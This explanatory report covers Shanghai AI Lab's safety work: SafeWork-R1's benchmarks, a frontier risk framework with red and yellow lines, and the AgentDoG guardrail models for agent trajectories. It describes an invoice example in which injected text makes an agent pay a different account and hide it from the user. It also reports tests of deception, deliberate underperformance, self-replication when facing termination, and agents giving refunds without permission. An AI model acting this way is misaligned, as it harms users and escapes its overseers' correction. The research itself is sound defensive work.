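Wang reports that SafeWork-R1 improved on Qwen by an average of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general ones. These are apparently relative gains, since the average safety score rose by 25.8 points. The largest rise, from 38.2 to 90.5, was on SIUO, which tests whether a model notices when harmless-looking inputs call for a cautious answer. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 50.5 to 59.6.

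AI45Research's model card, *SafeWork-R1*, also compares the model with commercial ones. FLAMES, in the third column, is a set of adversarial Chinese-language prompts that test a model's values. The general average covers five of the seven general benchmarks.

| Model | Safety average | FLAMES | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.6 | 16.8 | 84.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 75.3 | 38.1 | 72.6 |
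| GPT-4.1 | 84.1 | 33.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.4 | 39.1 | 61.2 |
| SafeWork-R1 | 89.2 | 65.3 | 68.9 |

These figures show how much the AI-45° Law depends on the choice of test. With the safety average as the vertical axis, Qwen was already slightly above the diagonal before the laboratory trained it, and SafeWork-R1 is 20 points above. With FLAMES as the vertical axis, every model in the table, including SafeWork-R1, is below it.

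The developers call the joint improvement "coevolution". Both averages rose, but the score on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 86.3 to 74.9. The developers describe this as no significant drop, although it is larger than the gain on GPQA Diamond. The comparison with Qwen also can't show that safety training left general ability unharmed. SafeWork-R1 had extra training in reasoning, partly on examples from stronger models, which alone could account for its higher general scores. A fairer comparison would be with a model that had the same reasoning training but no safety training.

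Wang says more carefully that safety and competence need not conflict if the base model is strong enough and the training is well designed. This is plausible, and SafeWork-R1 is some evidence for it. But the claim is hard to refute, because any failure could be blamed on a weak base model or poorly designed training.

SafeWork-R1's safety scores may be too favourable. The developers matched the verifier's training data to the categories of the benchmarks, so the model had in effect prepared for those kinds of questions. In a separate test with attacks spread over several turns of conversation, SafeWork-R1 gave harmless responses 90.24% of the time, against 81.02% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the judge was the safety verifier used to train SafeWork-R1, and a model can learn which harmful answers its verifier misses. When the developers read some of the conversations, they found that the verifier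 did not always give harmful answers high harm scores.

The developers also had 243 participants each talk with five models. They analysed the 237 usable sets of responses and rated SafeWork-R1 as comparable to the leading models. This test does not depend on the verifier, but its topics came from two of the benchmarks in the main evaluation, including SIUO.

All of these results come from the developers. The weights of SafeWork-R1 and three related models are public under a permissive licence, so outsiders can run their own tests. The commercial models in the comparison date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. SafeWork-R1's lead is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare today.

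One part of the project is close to Hu's older work. The developers used an explanation method to find out how the model arrives at safe answers, and cited the survey by Zhao and colleagues that Du and Liu had helped to write. At each step of the reasoning, they measured how much information the model's internal numbers contained about a safe reference answer. The measure rose sharply at a few points, often at words such as "Legal", "Avoid" and "Remember". The developers interpret these peaks as points where the model's reasoning turns to safety. The peaks could equally reflect a shortcut, in which certain words trigger a refusal whether or not the request is harmful. Telling the two apart would require more than a correlation, such as changing the internal numbers at a peak to see whether the answer changes.

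Xia Hu has no recorded role in SafeWork-R1. Zhou was its scientific director and Lu Chaochao its overall technical lead. The developers credit more than 100 people, including a Xuhao Hu but not Xia Hu. Xia Hu also did not co-write the papers by Yang and Sun on the AI-45° Law.

### The risk framework and its first test

Most of SafeWork-R1's safety tests concern harmful or unethical answers to a single user. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the laboratory and Concordia AI released in the same month, deals with risks such as a large cyberattack or the loss of human control. It covers identifying risks, setting thresholds for acting on them, and analysing, evaluating, mitigating and governing them.

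The analysis considers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a server and write a program to exploit it does little harm in a sealed test machine. The risk is much greater if the model has internet access and either a criminal group can use it or the model itself pursues a harmful goal. A change in any of the three factors can therefore require a new assessment, even when the model is the same.

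A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to it, and it serves as an early warning. The lines create three zones with different consequences:

- In the green zone, developers can release the model in the ordinary way and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, they need stronger safeguards and must control who can use the model and how.
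- In the red zone, they must suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk.

The terms come from the AI-45° Law, but the framework largely avoids the problem of measurement by setting a separate threshold for each risk. Good behaviour in other areas therefore can't offset a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, though someone still has to decide where each threshold lies.

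Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the first test, on 18 models from seven developers in China, the United States and France. It covered seven areas of risk:

| Risk area | Behaviour tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers; turning a flaw into a working attack | No model over the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge; finding errors in laboratory procedures | Most models possibly in the yellow zone |
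| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Secretly working towards a different goal | No model over the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy of itself on another machine | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
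| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone |

No model crossed a red line. The testers assigned no zone to collusion because that risk depends on how many systems interact and can't be judged from one model's capability. For biological and chemical risks, they could not rule out the yellow zone and wanted a more detailed study of how an attack might happen.

The headline result applies to a limited selection of models. The testers included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not the more capable Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the SafeWork-R1 team used for comparison in the same month. The trend was worse than the headline result, because newer models tended to have lower safety scores than older ones in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. In those areas, safety tended to fall as capability rose, whereas the AI-45° Law recommends that the two rise together.

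Xuhao Hu is again among the 36 people Shanghai AI Lab credits with the test, but Xia Hu is not. The test report cites the framework under the names of the two organisations, without individual authors. Version 1.5 of the report and Xia Hu's own safety papers at the laboratory both appeared in 2026.

The finding about red lines applies to mid-2025. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices on Concordia's monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The platform is separate from the laboratory's tests, so this threshold may not be one of the framework's red lines.

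The framework has reached version 2.0. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), by Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, adopts the earlier framework's red and yellow lines for models whose weights anyone can download. It adds society's resilience as a fourth part of the analysis and calls for more cautious thresholds before release, because a developer can't take the weights back.

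## Hu's safety work at the laboratory in 2026: risk tests and agent guardrails

Xia Hu is credited on the laboratory's main safety projects from January 2026, when it released AgentDoG, a family of models that check the work of AI agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as reading files, running code or sending messages. Hu and Chaochao Lu, the technical lead of SafeWork-R1, were AgentDoG's scientific directors, and Dongrui Liu and Jing Shao led the project. In February, Hu and Shao were the corresponding authors of a new version of the laboratory's frontier risk report. Hu was the only scientific director of AgentDoG 1.5, released in May. These credits don't show which parts of the work he designed himself.

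### AgentDoG

A guardrail model checks whether another model's output or actions are safe. Many, such as Llama Guard, check only the last message of a conversation. That isn't enough for an agent, which can do harm halfway through a task and then finish with a harmless-looking message. A step can also be dangerous only because of an earlier one. For example, sending a spreadsheet to a supplier is routine unless the agent has just copied customers' medical details into it.

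Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDoG*, therefore have their model judge the whole trajectory, which is the full record of an agent's observations, reasoning and actions on one task. A trajectory with steps t₁ to tₙ is unsafe if any step is:

y = unsafe ⇔ Unsafe(tᵢ) for at least one i

If the agent meets a malicious instruction and refuses it, the trajectory still counts as safe.

An unsafe trajectory also gets three labels, one each for the risk source (8 categories), the agent's failure mode (14) and the real-world harm (10). Older classifications put all of these in one list, where "prompt injection" might appear beside "unauthorised access", although the first is a cause and the second is something the agent does.

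Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a caterer's invoice. The invoice contains a line in tiny print that tells AI assistants to use a different bank account and not to bother the user about it. The agent sends €900 to that account and reports, "I've paid the invoice." A guardrail that read only this report would find nothing wrong. The whole trajectory gets these labels:

- Risk source: indirect prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads.
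- Failure mode: unconfirmed or over-privileged action, because the agent sent money to a new account without asking.
- Real-world harm: financial and economic harm.

If the caterer had printed an old account number by mistake, the risk source would be unreliable information, and the other two labels would stay the same. The failure mode is the hardest of the three labels to choose, because "failure to validate tool outputs" would also fit this case, but the scheme allows only one main label of each kind.

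Real records of agents doing harm are expensive to collect and often private, so the developers generated their training data. A planning program selects a source of risk, a failure, a harm and tools from a library of about 10,000. It also sets whether the agent will handle the risk or fail to. Language models then write the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' replies, with the risk inserted at the planned step. Automatic checks removed about 48% of the results, for example because the events did not match the labels. The dataset has more than 100,000 trajectories, and the developers used such data to fine-tune three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights.

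They made a test, ATBench, in the same way but with different tools. Its first version has 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories, with about nine turns each. Four language models labelled every trajectory and agreed on whether it was safe in 273 cases. People checked a fifth of these. Two experts reviewed each of the other 227, and a third settled any disagreements.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. R-Judge is a similar test by other researchers. The last three columns cover diagnosis on ATBench, and the developers trained a separate version of AgentDoG for that task.

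| Model | R-Judge, safe or unsafe | ATBench, safe or unsafe | Risk source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (Qwen3-4B) | 91.8 | 92.8 | 82.0 | 32.4 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 41.6 | 20.4 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.3 | 87.2 | 36.8 | 17.6 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.1 | 84.6 | 19.6 | 17.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 63.8 | 58.1 | – | – | – |

AgentDoG did very well for a model of its size. Its lead on ATBench is less impressive because the same pipeline produced both its training data and the test. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on R-Judge. AgentDoG's large lead in diagnosis also reflects its training, because the general models were given the list of categories in their instructions but had not been trained to use it. AgentDoG still named the wrong failure mode two times out of three.

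On ATBench, AgentDoG missed 4.4% of unsafe trajectories and raised false alarms on 10% of safe ones. Half of the test cases are unsafe, but the share would be much smaller in ordinary use. If 1 in 100 trajectories were unsafe, 10,000 trajectories would produce about 96 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so an operator would have to check about eleven alarms to find one real problem.

The part of AgentDoG closest to Hu's Texas work is a method for explaining why an agent took an action. It measures how much each step raised the probability of that action:

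Δᵢ = log P(action | steps 1 to i) − log P(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

If opening the invoice raised the probability of the wrong payment from 0.05 to 0.80, Δ would be log 16, or about 2.8. The method then scores each sentence in the most influential steps. It removes the sentence and records the fall in log-probability, as occlusion does. It also presents the sentence alone and records how much of the probability remains. The second score can identify a sentence that occlusion misses because another sentence has the same effect.

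In one of the developers' three examples, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The agent finds three contacts with that name, assumes the user means a colleague, and sends the money. AgentDoG ranked the sentence with this assumption among the main causes, while the same model without safety training pointed to the message confirming the payment. Three examples can't establish how reliable the method is. The method also has the old problem of faithfulness. Its probabilities come from AgentDoG and not from the agent that acted, so they show what would have moved AgentDoG towards the action, and the agent's own reasons may have been different.

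### AgentDoG 1.5

By May, the laboratory had extended the classification to two widely used agents. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on a user's own computer, keeps a memory between sessions and takes instructions through messaging apps. Codex is OpenAI's programming agent. For OpenClaw, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) adds risks such as contaminated memory and actions that bypass the user's approval. For Codex, it adds malicious instructions in code repositories and the destruction of a user's files. Hu also wrote a separate safety audit of OpenClaw's trajectories with Tianyu Chen, Dongrui Liu and others. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) cites this audit.

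The new models have between 0.8 and 8 billion weights, and the developers trained them on only about 1,000 examples. They chose the examples using influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how a training example would change its behaviour. The calculation uses gradients, which are lists with one number for each weight, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error on a given answer.

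For a set of sample trajectories, the developers wrote one answer that identifies the risk and one that misses it. They subtracted the gradient of the bad answer from that of the good one and averaged the differences. The result is a direction, g_guard, that represents better risk detection. Each candidate example z, with gradient g_z, then gets the score

s(z) = g_z · g_guard

In a model with two weights and a guard direction of (3, 1), an example with gradient (2, 1) scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, so training on it should help. An example with gradient (−1, 2) scores −1, so training on it should do slight harm. The developers kept the highest-scoring examples.

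The average gives more weight to samples on which the model already prefers the good answer, because these should be easier to learn from. As a result, the selection may give the least weight to the risks the model is worst at spotting. The figure of 1,000 examples also excludes much of the work. The developers selected the examples from a larger pool, used GPT-5.4 to write the reasoning for them, and trained the models further on the formats that OpenClaw and Codex use.

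The new version of ATBench has 1,000 trajectories and is much harder. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 90.0% on the old version to 69.0% on the new one, and the first AgentDoG's fell from 92.8% to 64.0%. The error rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | Unsafe trajectories missed | Safe trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.0 (4B) | 64.0% | 11% | 60% |
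| AgentDoG 1.5 (0.8B) | 60.3% | 31% | 48% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 (4B) | 72.4% | 20% | 35% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 (4B, unified) | 78.4% | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.7% | 13% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.4% | 29% | 18% |

Version 1.5 is more accurate than its predecessor because it raises fewer false alarms. But it misses about twice as many unsafe trajectories, which makes it a worse choice where a single missed attack would cause serious harm. The unified model, which was trained on judgement and diagnosis together, has the highest accuracy, but it identified the right risk source only 24.1% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the specialised 4B model.

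The developers also ran AgentDoG 1.5 as a live guardrail on OpenClaw. It checks the trajectory just before the agent delivers its final reply, and blocks the reply if it classifies the trajectory as unsafe. On a set of attacks involving leaks of hidden instructions and other internal information, the 4B model cut unsafe replies from 109 out of 260 to 70, while Llama Guard 3 prevented none. On another set, the 4B model cut unsafe replies from 33 out of 35 to 15, and Llama Guard 3 cut them slightly further, to 14.

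These tests include only cases in which blocking the reply could still prevent the harm. Blocking the reply could not prevent the loss in the invoice example, because the money is gone before the agent writes its report. The developers acknowledge this and recommend also checking selected tool calls, restricting what agents may do, and requiring human approval for risky actions. Their live results do not cover how often the guardrail blocks harmless replies, but its false alarms on ATBench suggest this could happen often.

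AgentDoG 1.5 can also help train safer agents. The developers used it to select examples of safe behaviour for a small Qwen3.5 model and then to score the model's actions during reinforcement learning. In the table, lower is better in the first two columns and higher is better in the last two.

| Training | Harm score (AgentHarm) | Successful attacks (AgentSecurityBench) | Ordinary tasks done (AgentDojo) | Ordinary tasks done (AgentDyn) |
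|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 90.4% | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| Ordinary examples only | 45.6% | 85.2% | 36.1% | 25.0% |
| Ordinary and safety examples | 20.3% | 23.8% | 42.5% | 6.1% |
| Both, then reinforcement learning | 18.0% | 46.8% | 53.0% | 22.8% |

By the developers' own figures, the fully trained model completed about a third fewer ordinary tasks than the original on AgentDojo and less than half as many on AgentDyn, although it improved on a test of calling software functions correctly. This contradicts their conclusion that the full training improves safety "while guaranteeing general task utility". The safety examples are not the only cause, since training on ordinary examples alone produced much of the decline. Reinforcement learning restored some of the lost usefulness, but the share of successful attacks also rose from 24% to 47%. The AI-45° Law recommends that safety and capability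 rise together, but they did not on these tests.

### Version 1.5 of the frontier risk report

AgentDoG monitors agents one task at a time, while Shanghai AI Lab's frontier risk report assesses more broadly what current models might do. Version 1.5, dated 15 February 2026, appears to be the latest. It covers 13 models available by 31 January, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several Chinese models. It updates five of the seven risk areas from the 2025 report, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. The largest change is that the researchers also tested countermeasures.

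In one experiment on the origins of dishonesty, the researchers fine-tuned four open models on a fixed amount of clean instructions mixed with flawed medical advice, varying the flawed share from 50% down to 1%. They then used MASK, a test that uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes and then puts the model in a situation where a lie would be useful. For example, a model that knows a product contains a harmful substance might have to answer a customer's question about it.

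Even with 1% flawed data, the rate of dishonest answers was about 30 percentage points higher than before fine-tuning for Qwen3-235B and about 24 points higher for Seed-OSS-36B. Models trained on bad medical advice were more likely to give dishonest answers about unrelated matters. Reducing the share of flawed data reduced dishonesty, but the researchers conclude that cleaning the data is not enough. This is a problem for data-centric AI, because a developer who removed 98% of the errors from a dataset might still get a dishonest model.

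These increases are relative to each original model, so they include any effect of the clean instructions. The experiment follows *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Xuhao Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compared its models with both the originals and a control group trained only on clean data. With 1% flawed data, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 25% relative to the original model and by more than 30% relative to the control, so clean data does not explain the fall. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by only 8%. On a second test, which measured deception, Llama did no worse with 5% flawed data than with none. The effect occurs in some models, but 1% is not a general threshold.

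In another experiment, ten models each tried to reverse the opinion of another language model, and succeeded in 82% to 99% of attempts. To make models harder to persuade, the researchers collected 9,566 records of human behaviour and had GPT-4o add reasoning and a personality analysis to each. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on these records, then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for keeping their position on topics they had strong views on.

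The average opinion shift fell by 62.36% for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 3.56 to 1.34, and by 48.94% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The 62.36% figure is slightly too high, because the eight individual scores behind the 3.56 average 3.33, which makes the reduction about 60%.

The training did not reduce the model's general ability on tests of programming and science. Those tests don't measure whether the model still changes its mind when given a good reason, and a merely stubborn model would also score well on opinion shift. The training also protects only the model that receives it, and does not make a persuasive model less dangerous to people.

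The report's results on agents that learn from experience are more worrying. In 40 test cases, agents stored past actions that had earned good feedback and consulted them when handling new requests. A customer-service agent might learn that refunds please customers and start offering them without permission. The average share of unsafe responses across 11 models rose from 12.5% without such memories to 66% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, giving no unsafe responses in either condition. Adding a safety reminder to the instructions lowered the average only to 53%, and the researchers call this kind of protection superficial.

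Reminders worked better for some models in another of their tests, in which agents looked for software online and found repositories containing malicious code. Without a reminder, every model used the code in more than 80% of cases. With one, the rate fell to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to 21% for GPT-5.2, but it stayed near 90% for Seed-OSS-36B. A reminder can thus work well when the danger is easy to recognise and the model reliably follows warnings, but it is less effective against a habit that the agent's own records describe as successful.

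In cybersecurity, models solved the easier exercises but failed those that required long planning, and the researchers describe the models' offensive abilities as limited. They also had one AI system attack a piece of software while another repaired it. After five rounds, the defence stopped 90% of attacks without disrupting the service. The report repeats a 2025 finding on deliberate underperformance, that models that are better at following instructions are also better at hiding their abilities when told to. The researchers also added a self-replication scenario in which the agent faces termination.

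The judgement about cyberattacks was soon out of date. In May, *AgentDoG 1.5* stated that models such as Claude Mythos Preview had substantially lowered the technical barriers to attacking agents. The severalfold rise in Concordia AI's risk indices also suggests that the judgement no longer holds.

### Hu's public role and views

Hu seems to have given few talks or interviews about AI safety. His January 2026 lecture in Hefei was mainly about making language models more efficient, so joint papers are the best evidence of his views on safety and governance. His work with Liu and Shao goes back at least to *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025). Liu, Ren and colleagues list Hu as the last author when they cite that paper.

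The clearest statement on governance is in the February risk report, where Shanghai AI Lab calls AI safety "a global public good" and urges developers to manage risks openly and together. Hu and the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, were among the report's 21 authors, so the wording may be the institution's more than Hu's. Hu is also listed as a contributor to the July 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international document on AI safety research, though he may not agree with every position in it.
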